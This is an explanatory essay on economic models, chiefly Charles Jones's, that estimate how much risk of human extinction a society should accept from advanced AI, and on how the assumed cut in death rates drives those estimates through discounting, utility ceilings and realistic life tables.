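# How assumed cuts in mortality change the extinction risk that models of AI growth tolerate

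## What the models ask and how a death rate enters them

Advanced artificial intelligence could make people much richer and healthier, and some researchers think it could also kill everyone. A few economic models estimate how large a chance of human extinction would be worth accepting for the benefits. *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, considers a society that is fairly averse to risk and an AI that raises consumption growth from 2% to 10% a year. Under the paper's assumptions, this society should accept an extinction risk of up to 4.9%. If the same AI also halves the yearly chance of dying, from 1% to 0.5%, the limit rises to 29.0%.

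Jones picked the halving as a round number to see what would follow, not as an estimate. He reasoned that an AI able to speed up growth that much would surely also bring medical advances, perhaps cures for cancer and heart disease. The philosopher Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, instead supposes that everyone's death rate falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old. Neither figure is a forecast, and Jones told the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (2024), in *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, that his results are neither predictive nor prescriptive. The assumption still matters because it can multiply the extinction risk a model tolerates by six.

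In these deliberately simple models, a decision-maker either adopts the AI or does without it. Adoption carries a one-time chance of immediate extinction. If humanity survives, the benefits begin at once. The risk cutoff is the highest chance of extinction at which adoption is still the better choice in the model.

The approach grew out of the economics of valuing life. Hall and Jones (2007), in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, used it to explain why Americans spend a rising share of their income on health. Once people live comfortably, a third car adds much less to their lives than an extra year would. Jones (2016), in *Life and Growth*, applied the same reasoning to technologies that can kill people, and found that a society may come to value safety over faster growth.

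### Death rates and discounting

The death rate, m, is the yearly chance of dying, which demographers also call the "mortality hazard". It is m0 without advanced AI and m1 after AI succeeds. The mortality cut, f, is the share of the death rate that AI removes, so f = (m0 − m1)/m0, and halving the death rate means f = 0.5.

The simple versions of these models hold the death rate constant through life. A person with death rate m has a chance e^(−mt) of being alive after t years. At 1% a year, that chance is 37% after one century and 14% after two. Adding up these chances over all future years gives the remaining life expectancy, which equals 1/m. It is 100 years at a death rate of 1% and 200 years at 0.5%. Bostrom's healthy 20-year-old, with a death rate of about 0.07%, would live another 1,400 years on average.

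Real people's death rates climb with age instead of staying constant. Hall and Jones, who start with a constant rate before moving to a model that includes age, call it "simple but unrealistic". Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, trace it to the economist Olivier Blanchard, whose 1985 model is called "perpetual youth" because an old person in it has the same prospects as a young one. A constant rate lets one number describe everybody's future, but that future can differ from real people's. Jones's 1% gives everyone another 100 years on average, whereas an American aged 40 can expect another 40.7, according to Kearsley (2026), in *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*, which lists the figures that the US health department uses to weigh the costs and benefits of its rules.

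Most of the models also discount the future. The discount rate, ρ, is the yearly rate at which a model reduces the weight of future life. At 1%, a year of life a century from now counts about 37% as much as a year now. The death rate, m, separately accounts for the chance that a person won't be alive then. The weight on a year t years ahead is e^(−ρt) for discounting times e^(−mt) for survival, or e^(−(ρ+m)t), so the rates add, and a higher death rate has the same effect on this weight as a higher discount rate. Growiec and Prettner assume away every reason for impatience except the risk of dying. A selfish individual then discounts the future at the sum of the individual death rate and the yearly risk of human extinction.

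Births have the opposite effect if the decision-maker cares about a whole population or family line, because newcomers replace the dead. Growiec and Prettner therefore subtract the birth rate, b, from the discount rate. Jones's model has the same feature, because his planner adds up the well-being of everyone alive at each date, whenever they were born. His effective discount rate is ρ − b, which he sets at 1%, and this value replaces ρ when a formula below is applied to his model. Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, so births do not enter his calculation.

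### Why wealth runs into a ceiling

To compare extra income with extra years, a model needs a measure of how good a year of life is at a given level of consumption. Economists call it utility. Jones uses a standard form, in which c is consumption per person and ū is a constant:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

The parameter γ, risk aversion, governs how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. At γ = 2, the value used to get the 4.9% and the 29.0%, the formula reduces to ū − 1/c. Jones sets today's American consumption at 1 and ū at 7, so a year of life today has a utility of 6. Doubling consumption raises that to 6.5, a tenfold increase raises it to 6.9, and infinite consumption would raise it to 7. So however rich AI makes people, the extra consumption can raise the utility of a year of life by at most a sixth. Any γ above 1 produces a ceiling of this kind. At γ = 1 there is no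 ceiling, and very large risks are worth taking in the model for growth alone.

The 6 comes from evidence on what people pay for safety. Suppose each of 10,000 people would give up $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, which economists call the value of a statistical life. Jones took $10 million as typical for a 40-year-old with perhaps 40 years left, or about $250,000 per year of life. Consumption per person was around $40,000 a year. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the value of a life-year, v, of about six years of average consumption.

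Both dollar figures are now out of date, but their ratio has barely changed. Kearsley's central value for a statistical life in 2026 is $14.1 million, and the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), with values updated in March 2026, gives $14.2 million for 2025. A value of $14.1 million spread over 40.7 years is about $346,000 a year. Consumption per person has also risen, to $58,499 in 2024 according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Per Capita Personal Consumption Expenditures*. Dividing the yearly value of life by consumption gives 5.9.

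Despite this agreement, the estimate of 6 remains uncertain. Kearsley's low and high values, $6.6 million and $21.5 million, would put v at about 2.8 and 9. The estimate also depends on whether the remaining years of life are discounted. Jones divides by undiscounted years, but the health department discounts them first when it values a life-year. At 3% a year, discounting shrinks 40.7 years to 23.1 and raises the value of each to $611,000, or more than ten years of consumption.

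Jones sets the utility of death to zero. The number is arbitrary, but it means that a life worth living must have positive utility. When γ is above 1, the rest of the formula is negative, so the constant ū is needed to make utility positive. Without it, everyone would be better off dead. Adding a constant to utility changes no decision in most economic problems, but Hall and Jones stress that it matters a great deal here, because a higher utility for each year makes additional years more attractive relative to additional goods. Extinction also has a value of zero, because everyone's utility stops and nothing that happens afterwards changes the total.

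### The general rule for the risk cutoff

Write U0 for the value of the future without AI and U1 for its value if AI succeeds. If δ is the one-time chance of extinction, adoption delivers U1 with probability 1 − δ and zero otherwise, so its expected value is (1 − δ) × U1. The model favours adoption as long as this exceeds U0. Setting the two equal gives the cutoff:

risk cutoff = 1 − U0/U1

An AI that doubles the value of the future would justify an extinction risk of up to 50%, and one that adds 5% would justify slightly less than 5%. In Jones's model, growth of 10% a year adds roughly 5%, because consumption is already most of the way to the ceiling. If successful AI also halves the death rate, it adds about 41% to the value of the future, so the cutoff is 29.0%.

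### The part that comes from health alone

Suppose AI lowers the death rate but doesn't change the quality of each year of life. The health-only cutoff is the part of the risk cutoff that comes from lower mortality alone. To derive it, let u be the constant utility of a year of life.

1. A life with death rate m, discounted at ρ, is worth u × 1/(ρ + m), which is the sum of the weights e^(−(ρ+m)t) over all future years, times u.
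2. The general rule therefore gives 1 − (ρ + m1)/(ρ + m0) = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + ρ).
3. Since m0 − m1 = f × m0, the health-only cutoff is f × m0/(m0 + ρ).

Jones uses a death rate of 1% and an effective discount rate of 1%. Without AI, life is therefore worth 1/0.02 = 50 discounted years. Halving the death rate raises this to 1/0.015, or about 66.7. The cutoff is then 1 − 50/66.7 = 25%, which matches the formula's 0.5 × 0.01/0.02. So most of the 29.0% comes from the lower death rate, not from getting richer. The formula simplifies slightly by holding the quality of a year fixed. If AI did nothing for the economy and consumption grew at 2% a year either way, Jones's full equation would give about 26%.

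The result no longer depends on utility, so risk aversion, the ceiling and the value of a life-year do not affect it. This is why the health assumption raises the tolerated risk so much in a model that is otherwise cautious. Changing v from 6 to the 2.8 or the 9 implied by the official range moves Jones's cutoff for growth alone from 4.9% to about 9% or about 3%, respectively, while the health-only cutoff stays at 25%. Jones explains that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". In a May 2023 lecture at Markus' Academy, an online series hosted from Princeton, he described the health bargain as trading lives against lives, whereas growth alone trades lives against consumption.

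The cutoff rises linearly with f. At Jones's inputs, each further tenth of the death rate that AI removes adds five percentage points of tolerable extinction risk. Life expectancy does not rise linearly, as the table shows for a death rate of 1% without AI.

| Mortality cut, f | Life expectancy after AI (years) | Health-only cutoff, ρ = 0 | ρ = 1% | ρ = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 111 | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
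| 0.5 | 200 | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 90% | 45% | 22.5% |
| 0.99 | 10,000 | 99% | 49.5% | 24.8% |

At a discount rate of 1%, raising the assumed life expectancy from 1,000 years to 10,000 moves the cutoff by 4.5 points, much less than raising it from 111 years to 200. The cutoff depends on the share of deaths that AI prevents, and once AI has prevented nine in ten, few remain to prevent.

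Discounting limits every cutoff in the column. Even if AI abolished death, so that f = 1, the health-only cutoff could not exceed m0/(m0 + ρ), which is 50% when both rates are 1% and 25% when the discount rate is 3% instead. This is because an endless life is worth only 1/ρ discounted years. When both rates are 1%, that is 100 years, compared with 50 without AI, so the risk is worth taking only if the chance of survival is at least one half. Without discounting, the cutoff equals f, as in Bostrom's simplest model when AI does not change the quality of life.

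The cutoff also depends on the death rate without AI. For the same proportional cut in mortality, a higher initial death rate raises the cutoff, which offsets some of the effect of discounting. With ρ at 1%, halving a death rate of 2% gives a cutoff of 33%, while halving a death rate of 1% gives 25%. People who would otherwise die sooner have less to lose from the gamble, and the years they could gain come sooner, so they are discounted less.

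## Jones's model: AI halves the death rate

The 4.9% and the 29.0% come from the second of two models in Jones's paper. In the first model, society chooses how many years to run the AI. Each year of use raises consumption by about 10% and adds a 1% risk of extinction, and AI has no effect on health. Another year of use is worth the risk as long as a year of life is worth less than ten years of consumption, which is the 10% gain divided by the 1% risk. A year of life is worth about six years of consumption today, so running the AI for some time is worth the risk.

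How much extinction risk society should accept depends on its risk aversion, γ. At γ = 1, the value of a life-year rises very slowly with income, and society should run the AI for 40 years. By then consumption has grown 55-fold and the accumulated risk of extinction is one in three. At γ = 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is up 57% and the accumulated risk is 4%. If the AI's extinction risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, society shouldn't switch it on at either value of γ.

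In the second model, the only choice is whether to adopt the AI, not how long to run it. The AI can also lower the death rate.

### The formula for the cutoff

In symbols, the total that Jones's planner adds up is

U = ∫ e^(−ρt) × N(t) × u(c(t)) dt, from t = 0 to infinity

Here N(t) is the population at date t, which grows at the birth rate minus the death rate, b − m. Consumption per person, c(t), grows at a constant rate g. Because all the rates are constant, the integral has an exact solution. With today's population and consumption both set to 1, and γ above 1, it is

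U(g, m) = ū/(ρ − b + m) − 1/[(γ − 1) × (ρ − b + m + (γ − 1)g)]

The first term is the value of the future if everyone lived at the utility ceiling, ū, from the first day. The second term subtracts the shortfall that exists because people are not yet that rich. Faster growth closes the shortfall sooner, and infinite consumption removes it at once.

The calculation below uses γ = 2, ū = 7, an effective discount rate and a death rate of 1% each, and growth of 2% a year without AI.

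1. Without AI, the future is worth 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 350 − 25 = 325.
2. If AI raises growth to 10% and leaves the death rate alone, the future is worth 7/0.02 − 1/0.12 = 350 − 8.3 = 341.7. The cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7 = 4.9%.
3. If AI also halves the death rate, the future is worth 7/0.015 − 1/0.115 = 466.7 − 8.7 = 458.0. The cutoff is 1 − 325/458.0 = 29.0%.

Jones's equation (6) makes this comparison in one line. Nobody can observe ū directly, so he replaces it with v + 1/(γ − 1), where v is the value of a life-year:

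1 − δ* = {[v + 1/(γ − 1)]/(ρ − b + m0) − [1/(γ − 1)]/[ρ − b + m0 + (γ − 1)g0]} ÷ {the same expression with the death rate and growth rate under AI}

With v fixed at 6, ū is 7 at γ = 2 and 6.5 at γ = 3. Population size cancels out, so a planner for a small country would reach the same cutoff as one for the whole world.

### Growth alone, and growth with a halved death rate

Jones calculates the cutoff for three values of γ, two kinds of economic success and two death rates. "Infinite consumption" is his version of a singularity, in which AI makes everyone infinitely rich on the day it is adopted.

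| Risk aversion, γ | 10% growth, death rate stays at 1% | 10% growth, death rate falls to 0.5% | Infinite consumption, death rate stays at 1% | Infinite consumption, death rate falls to 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

In the top row, the utility ceiling is so high that it barely limits the value of consumption, and the prospect of infinite consumption justifies a 93.4% chance of killing everyone. Jones finds such conclusions unappealing and takes them as a reason to use a γ above 1.

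In the other two rows, infinite consumption without a health gain is worth barely more than 10% growth is. At γ = 2, people today are one-seventh below the ceiling. After discounting, ordinary growth of 2% a year would close half of that gap anyway, so infinite consumption adds only the other half, or 7.1%. At γ = 3, the gap is one-thirteenth and ordinary growth closes two-thirds of it, which leaves 2.6%.

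The low tolerance for risk in these columns does not depend on Jones's assumption that all the danger comes at once. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the yearly risk of extinction instead rises with consumption, up to a limit. With risk aversion above 1, the planner in that model also accepts very little risk, however much AI speeds up growth.

If growth is 10%, halving the death rate raises the cutoff by similar amounts at all three values of γ: 22 percentage points at γ = 1.01, 24 at γ = 2 and 25 at γ = 3. The relative increase is largest when γ is high, because growth alone then justifies so little risk. Halving the death rate makes the cutoff about six times as high at γ = 2 and about 14 times as high at γ = 3.

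Jones doesn't report results for γ between 1.01 and 2, although *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model*, an online commentary on the paper, puts measured risk aversion at around 1.5. With γ = 1.5 in equation (6), the cutoff rises from 10% for growth alone to 34% if AI also halves the death rate. So the choice of γ makes a large difference to the risk worth taking for growth alone, but a small one when the health gains are included.

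Differences in wealth have a similar effect. Jones points out that poorer people have more to gain from growth and should accept more risk to get it. With γ = 2 and growth alone, the cutoff is 10% for a society with half the American level of consumption and 2.4% for one with twice the American level. If AI also halves the death rate, they rise to 33% and 27%. The poorer society still tolerates more risk, but the gap is much smaller relative to the cutoffs.

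### Why a lower death rate counts for so much

Jones's first model is the simplest illustration of how mortality gains are "in the same units" as extinction risk. If running the AI brings a yearly extinction risk of δ and the ordinary death rate is m, a person's chance of surviving T years is e^(−(δ+m)T), which depends only on the sum of the two rates. An AI that adds one percentage point of extinction risk and removes half a point of ordinary mortality raises the yearly chance of dying by half a point. If it removed a full point, the yearly chance of dying would stay the same, and any growth would be a net benefit.

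Extra consumption cannot offset extinction risk in this direct way. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2025) summed up the individual's point of view as "I don't care what kills me, I care about not dying". The model applies this indifference to society as a whole, so a 10% chance of everyone dying is as bad as the certain death of 10% of people. Jones acknowledges that many people would consider the first worse.

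The formula can also compare gains in health with gains in wealth. Suppose one AI makes everyone infinitely rich but leaves the death rate at 1%, while another improves only health and leaves growth at 2%. At γ = 2, the second is as valuable as the first if it cuts the death rate by about 14%. At γ = 3, a cut of 5% is enough. Under the model's utility function, whether AI delivers modest medical progress therefore matters more than whether it delivers 10% growth or unlimited wealth.

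Jones hadn't expected the health gain to make such a difference. He revised the model for publication in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma*, and in the San Francisco talk he gave lower cutoffs for growth alone, about 2% at γ = 2 and 0.5% at γ = 3. Halving the death rate still raised the cutoff at γ = 3 to about 25%. He told the audience that he had thought of himself as "a half a percent person", but that his preferences now seemed to imply 25%.

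### Smaller and larger cuts in mortality

Jones tries only two death rates after AI, 1% and 0.5%. The next table adds rows for other death rates, calculated from equation (6) with growth at 10% and all his other inputs unchanged. For example, with a death rate of 0.9% and γ = 2, the future with AI is worth 7/0.019 − 1/0.119 = 368.4 − 8.4 = 360.0, and the cutoff is 1 − 325/360.0 = 9.7%.

| Death rate after AI | Mortality cut, f | Life expectancy after AI (years) | Cutoff at γ = 2 | Cutoff at γ = 3 |
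|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 100 | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 0.9% | 0.1 | 111 | 9.7% | 6.8% |
| 0.75% | 0.25 | 133 | 17.0% | 14.2% |
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 200 | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| 0.25% | 0.75 | 400 | 41.0% | 38.8% |
| 0 | 1 | no limit | 53.0% | 51.1% |

Cutting the death rate by only 10%, a fifth of the assumed halving, doubles the cutoff at γ = 2 and more than triples it at γ = 3. Someone who expects only this smaller cut should still tolerate far more risk than growth alone would justify. If AI eliminated every cause of death except the initial gamble, the cutoff would still be near one half, because discounting limits the value of an endless life.

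Between these ends the cutoff rises almost linearly with the assumed mortality cut, as the health-only cutoff does, so an error of ten percentage points in the assumed cut changes the cutoff by about five points anywhere in this range. At γ = 2, that is as much as faster growth contributes in total.

### Fewer deaths or more births

Because births offset deaths in Jones's formula, an AI that left the death rate at 1% but raised the birth rate by half a percentage point would have the same cutoff of 29.0%.

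*Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model* objects that Jones lets AI change the death rate but holds the birth rate fixed, when an AI powerful enough to double lifespans would probably affect births too. It therefore replaces the two rates with a single population growth rate. If AI raises this rate from 1% to 2% a year and consumption becomes infinite, the cutoff is 52%. Even faster population growth would justify almost any extinction risk.

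The commentary then gives additional people diminishing value, as Jones does with additional consumption. The mildest version of this change lowers the 52% to 36%, and a stronger one lowers it to 8%. So a planner's tolerance for risk depends heavily on whether doubling the number of people doubles the value of the future. Jones's formula assumes that it does, though this assumption is easy to miss.

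This objection is weaker if the model describes one person's choice. Someone who cares only about their own life, discounts it at 1% a year and has a 1% yearly chance of dying would use the same formula without the birth rate and get the same 29.0%. Their gain is entirely extra years of their own life, so the question is whether an AI that halved death rates would really give them another hundred years.

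### Does halving the death rate double life expectancy?

Jones cites AI's existing uses in protein folding, drug discovery and image evaluation as evidence that it will bring medical advances. These are tools for research and diagnosis, and he gives no figure for the deaths they have prevented. By his reasoning, some health gain is likely in any world where AI transforms the economy. But in San Francisco he called the halving "very speculative", and said that growth of 10% was speculative too.

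Halving the death rate raises life expectancy to 200 years because the death rate in the model is the same at every age. If death rates rise with age, a person who escapes one cause of death in old age soon faces another, so halving the rate at every age falls far short of doubling life expectancy.

Demographers measure this effect with life table entropy, which is roughly the percentage by which life expectancy rises when death rates at all ages fall by 1%. As *Cross-sectional Average Length of Life Entropy (ℋCAL)* explains, entropy is 1 when death rates are the same at every age, and 0 when everyone dies at the same age. It is 1 in Jones's model. Figures from the longevity physician Peter Attia imply a much lower entropy of about 0.13 for Japanese men. Their death rates would have to fall by 9.5% at all ages to raise their life expectancy from 82 years to 83, a gain of 1.2%.

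If each further year required another 9.5% cut in the death rate, halving the rate would give these men about seven more years, since 0.905⁷ is about 0.50. Attia notes that each additional year requires a larger cut than the last, so the gain would be less than seven years.

Estimates for particular diseases give a similar number. The demographer Olshansky, in *The Battle for Long Life Has Been Accomplished*, reports that a cure for cancer would add about three years to life expectancy and a cure for heart disease about four and a half. If the two gains add up, they come to about seven and a half years. Jones mentions the same two cures when he motivates the halving. Together they might come close to halving death rates, but people would still live far less than 200 years.

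An American aged 40 can expect to live another 40.7 years. Suppose AI adds seven years, and both lifespans are treated as certain for simplicity. Discounted at 1%, 40.7 years are worth 33.4 and 47.7 years are worth 37.9. The health-only cutoff is then about 12%, roughly half the 25% that Jones's constant death rate gives. Adding 10% growth at γ = 2 raises the full cutoff to about 18%, compared with his 29.0%. This rough calculation covers one selfish person, but it suggests that halving the death rate still matters a great deal with realistic ages at death, and that much of its effect in Jones's model comes from very long lives.

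The timing of the benefit in his model supports this reading. If AI carries a 29% risk of immediate extinction, a person is less likely to be alive with AI than without it for the first 69 years. After that, the lower death rate makes up for the initial danger. With a constant death rate of 1%, half of today's population would still be alive at that point even without AI, but few real adults will live another 69 years.

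Doubling life expectancy in a real population would require AI to slow ageing itself. Olshansky calculates that curing all fatal diseases would raise life expectancy at birth only to about 90, because the body would still wear out. If each extra year again required a 9.5% cut in death rates, the rates for Japanese men would have to fall by more than 80% for their life expectancy to reach even 100. Olshansky thinks medicine can modify ageing and favours research on treatments that do so, though he considers more healthy years a better goal than longer lives. An AI that slowed ageing enough could justify Jones's 200 years, but it would have to achieve much more than the cures for cancer and heart disease that Jones uses as examples.

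The starting life expectancy of 100 years is also too high for any large population, but this matters less. At 2019 death rates, an American newborn could expect to live 79.0 years and a 65-year-old another 19.7, according to *The effect of the COVID-19 pandemic on life expectancy in the USA*. Worldwide, life expectancy at birth in 2023 was 76.3 years for women and 71.5 for men, according to *Global age-sex-specific all-cause mortality and life expectancy estimates for 204 countries*. A constant death rate of 1.27% would match the American figure of 79 years. Halving that rate in equation (6) gives a cutoff of 32% at γ = 2, three points higher than Jones's figure. This correction makes the gamble look slightly better, but correcting the size of the gain makes it look considerably worse.

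The model also assumes that the death rate falls on the day society adopts the AI. Jones's more recent work gives reasons to doubt this. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he argues that the large economic gains will come only once AI can automate nearly all the tasks that hold back production and research, whereas a bad actor might need only one superhuman skill, such as software engineering, to do great damage. His slides for a May 2026 Stanford talk illustrate the delay with self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after DARPA, the US defence research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles in 2005.

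## The same halving when future generations count

The 29.0% applies to a planner who cares little about the distant future. At Jones's baseline rates, all the life lived in a year two centuries from now counts for about 2% as much as this year's. Longtermists would discount the future less, because they want future generations to count for much more. Jones found that they should tolerate less risk if AI only makes people richer, since extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who could have been born later. But he found that they should tolerate far more if AI also halves the death rate.

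He lowered the planner's effective discount rate, which is the discount rate ρ minus the birth rate b, from 1% to −0.45%. The effective rate is negative when the birth rate exceeds the discount rate, as it would with a birth rate of 1% and a discount rate of 0.55%. In this test AI also makes consumption infinite on the first day, though growth of 10% a year gives very similar results.

At γ = 2, the lower discount rate reduces the cutoff from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI has no effect on health, but raises it from 30.4% to 91.2% if AI halves the death rate. At γ = 3, the cutoff likewise falls from 2.6% to 0.9% without the health gain and rises from 26.9% to 91.0% with it. So in this model, if AI halves the death rate, a planner who cares more about future generations should accept a higher risk of extinction, up to about 91%.

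### Why less discounting can raise the cutoff

When AI brings only wealth, the main beneficiaries are people who live in the next century or so. Consumption grows at 2% a year even without AI, so later generations would come close to the utility ceiling anyway. They would gain little from AI but would never live if it caused extinction, and a lower discount rate gives them more weight. As the total rate, ρ − b + m, approaches zero, so does the cutoff, and even infinite consumption justifies no risk. Jones likens this to the philosopher William MacAskill's argument in *What We Owe the Future*.

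A lower death rate benefits every generation. It also makes later generations larger, because Jones holds births at a fixed percentage of the population. Halving a death rate of 1% therefore permanently adds half a percentage point to yearly population growth. After a century there are 1.6 times as many people as there would have been without AI, and after a thousand years there are 148 times as many. The planner adds up everyone's well-being, so these additional people account for most of the benefit.

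The figures for γ = 2 come from the same formula as before:

1. Without AI, the total rate is −0.45% + 1% = 0.55%, and the future is worth 7/0.0055 − 1/0.0255 = 1,233.5.
2. If AI brings infinite consumption and leaves the death rate alone, the future is worth 7/0.0055 = 1,272.7. The cutoff is 1 − 1,233.5/1,272.7 = 3.1%.
3. If AI also halves the death rate, the total rate falls to 0.05% and the future is worth 7/0.0005 = 14,000. The cutoff is 1 − 1,233.5/14,000 = 91.2%.

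Halving the death rate always lowers the total rate by half a percentage point. At Jones's baseline the total rate falls from 2% to 1.5%, but here it falls from 0.55% to almost zero. As the total rate with AI approaches zero, the value of the future with AI grows without limit while the value without AI stays finite, so any risk short of certain extinction becomes acceptable.

The table shows the cutoffs from the health-only formula, with ρ − b in place of ρ, at several effective rates. The last column shows the cutoff for infinite consumption with no health gain, which moves in the opposite direction from the health-only cutoff as the effective rate changes.

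| Effective discount rate, ρ − b | Discounted years of life without AI | Discounted years with the death rate halved | Health-only cutoff | Infinite consumption alone, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 25 | 28.6 | 12.5% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 50 | 66.7 | 25% | 7.1% |
| 0% | 100 | 200 | 50% | 4.8% |
| −0.25% | 133 | 400 | 66.7% | 3.9% |
| −0.45% | 182 | 2,000 | 90.9% | 3.1% |

Low discounting also makes the cutoff more sensitive to the assumed health gain. At an effective rate of −0.45%, each tenth of the death rate that AI removes raises the health-only cutoff by 18 percentage points, compared with five at the baseline. A 10% cut in mortality would therefore justify a risk of 18%. A 55% cut, slightly more than Jones assumes, would make the value of the future infinite and justify any risk short of certainty.

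The 91% also depends on population growth over a very long time. Half the value of the future with AI comes from life more than 1,386 years from now. By then, the population would be about a thousand times as large as without AI, or 8 trillion people if it would otherwise have stayed at 8 billion.

Birth rates might well fall long before then. If they fall after a century by enough to return population growth to its old rate, while the death rate stays at 0.5%, the health-only cutoff is 33% instead of 91%. If they fall after 500 years, it is 69%. If they fall immediately by as much as the death rate does, it is zero, because the population at each date is then the same size as it would have been without AI, and the planner doesn't care whether it is made up of people who live longer or new people who replace those who died.

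### Longer lives without faster population growth

Jones anticipates the worry about the fixed birth rate and answers it with another example. Suppose N people are born every year, each lives for exactly LE years, and each year of life has the same utility, u(c). At any time N × LE people are alive. With no discounting and a chance δ of extinction, the expected value of each year is

W = (1 − δ) × N × LE × u(c)

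Doubling the lifespan, LE, doubles the number of people alive and therefore the value, so the planner would accept an extinction risk of up to 50% to double it.

Jones takes the example to show that permanently faster population growth is not important to his argument. He is right that longer lives can justify enormous risks without it. But the fixed birth rate still makes a large difference to the number, which is 50% in one case and 91% in the other.

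The 50% figure also requires a weaker ethical assumption than the 91%. AI doesn't change the number of births each year in the 50% case, so the planner only has to think that a 200-year life is twice as good as a 100-year one. To reach 91%, the planner must also think that adding new people is as valuable as extending the lives of people who would have existed anyway.

With realistic ages at death, halving death rates adds something like seven years to life expectancy instead of a hundred. Under the rule in this example, 1 − LE0/LE1, raising American life expectancy at birth from 79 years to 86 would justify a risk of about 8%, even for a planner who does not discount the future at all. The same seven years justified about 12% for a selfish 40-year-old who discounts at 1%, because they are a larger addition relative to the 40.7 years that person has left than to a whole lifetime. So once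 the health gain is realistic, caring about future generations can lower the tolerable risk.

### The version published in 2024

The revised model that Jones published in *American Economic Review: Insights* no longer has this jump to 91%. Tom Houlden explains in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024), a summary for readers outside economics, that the new model separates two kinds of discounting that the old one combined. People discount their own future at an individual rate, and the planner discounts the lives of later generations at a social rate.

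The planner first calculates the lifetime utility of someone born on a given date, discounting each year of their life at the individual rate plus the death rate. The planner then adds up these lifetime utilities across all birth dates, discounting them at the social rate. A longtermist can therefore set the social rate close to zero and still respect people's impatience about their own lives. Houlden noted in 2024 that the White House had recently endorsed a social rate of 2% and that the UK used 3.5%, whereas longtermists would generally choose less than 1%.

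Let ρ now be the individual rate, and let s be the social rate minus the growth rate of births. If AI does not change the number of births at any date, Houlden's description leads to this total:

W = ū/[s × (ρ + m)] − 1/[(γ − 1) × (ρ + m + (γ − 1)g) × (s + (γ − 1)g)]

With both discount rates at 1% and Jones's other inputs unchanged, the formula reproduces the cutoffs for growth alone that he gave in San Francisco, about 2% at γ = 2 and 0.5% at γ = 3.

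| Social rate minus growth of births, s | 10% growth alone, γ = 2 | With the death rate halved, γ = 2 | 10% growth alone, γ = 3 | With the death rate halved, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.2% | 26.7% | 0.5% | 25.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 25.2% | 0.1% | 25.0% |
| Approaching 0 | 0% | 25% | 0% | 25% |

Less social discounting still reduces the risk worth taking for growth, for the same reason as before, but it hardly affects the risk worth taking for health. Halving the death rate raises the value of a lifetime by the same proportion in every generation, and extinction would eliminate every generation, so the number of generations and their weights cancel out. This leaves the health-only cutoff, which is 25% at an individual discount rate of 1%.

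Houlden gives the same figure. Jones adds in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025) that this result is "true even if the social discount rate falls to zero". He repeated it a few months later in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025).

In the revised model, the cutoff depends on how impatient people are about their own lives. It would be 50% if they did not discount their future at all, as in the example with fixed lifespans, and 12.5% if they discounted it at 3%. Economists can look for evidence of this impatience in how people save and borrow. That is an advantage over the 2023 model, where the cutoff depended on the planner's attitude to people who might live thousands of years from now.

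Both versions still favour the gamble, because they assume that a world without AI keeps getting richer by 2% a year while its death rate stays at 1% forever. A longtermist would therefore risk almost nothing for faster growth, since the world eventually becomes rich anyway, but would risk a great deal for longer lives, which in these models come only with AI.

Suppose instead that ordinary medical progress would halve the death rate for everyone born more than a century from now. In the revised model, the health-only cutoff becomes 0.25 × (1 − e^(−100s)). It falls from 25% to 16% if s is 1% and to 2.4% if s is 0.1%. It approaches zero as s does, because AI would only bring the health gain forward, and the generations who benefit would be a tiny share of all those at risk. In the 2023 model with an effective rate of −0.45%, halving the death rate after a century without AI lowers the health-only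 cutoff from 91% to 38%. At the baseline rate of 1%, it lowers the cutoff only from 25% to 22%. The more weight a planner gives to future generations, the more the result depends on what medicine could eventually achieve without advanced AI.

### When additional people count for less

The 91% also follows from total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being. Houlden points out the notorious consequence that a total utilitarian should accept a 50–50 gamble between extinction and slightly more than doubling total welfare, and keep accepting it each time it is offered. After ten such gambles, humanity's chance of survival would be less than 0.1%.

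To avoid this, the online commentary on Jones's model gives additional people diminishing value, which lowers its cutoff from 52% to 36% or 8%. A lower cutoff makes sense, since a planner who cares less about additional people should risk less to get them, but the numbers are unreliable.

The milder variant values a population of N people at ln N, the natural logarithm. If the population starts at N0 and grows at a rate n, this equals ln N0 + nt after t years. The commentary sets N0 to 1, which removes the first term, on the grounds that shifting or rescaling a utility function doesn't change any decision. That is true only if the shift applies to every outcome. Here the value of extinction stays at zero while the value of every surviving population changes, so the shift alters how much the planner would lose from extinction.

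Ignoring any gain in wealth, and writing n0 and n1 for population growth without and with AI, the cutoff in this variant is

(n1 − n0)/(n1 + ρ × ln N0)

The table uses growth rates of 1% and 2% and a discount rate of 3%, which match Jones's baseline. The rows differ only in the unit the planner uses to count people.

| Unit of population | N0 | ln N0 | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's whole population | 1 | 0 | 50% |
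| Billions of people | 8 | 2.1 | 12% |
| Individual people | 8 billion | 22.8 | 1.4% |

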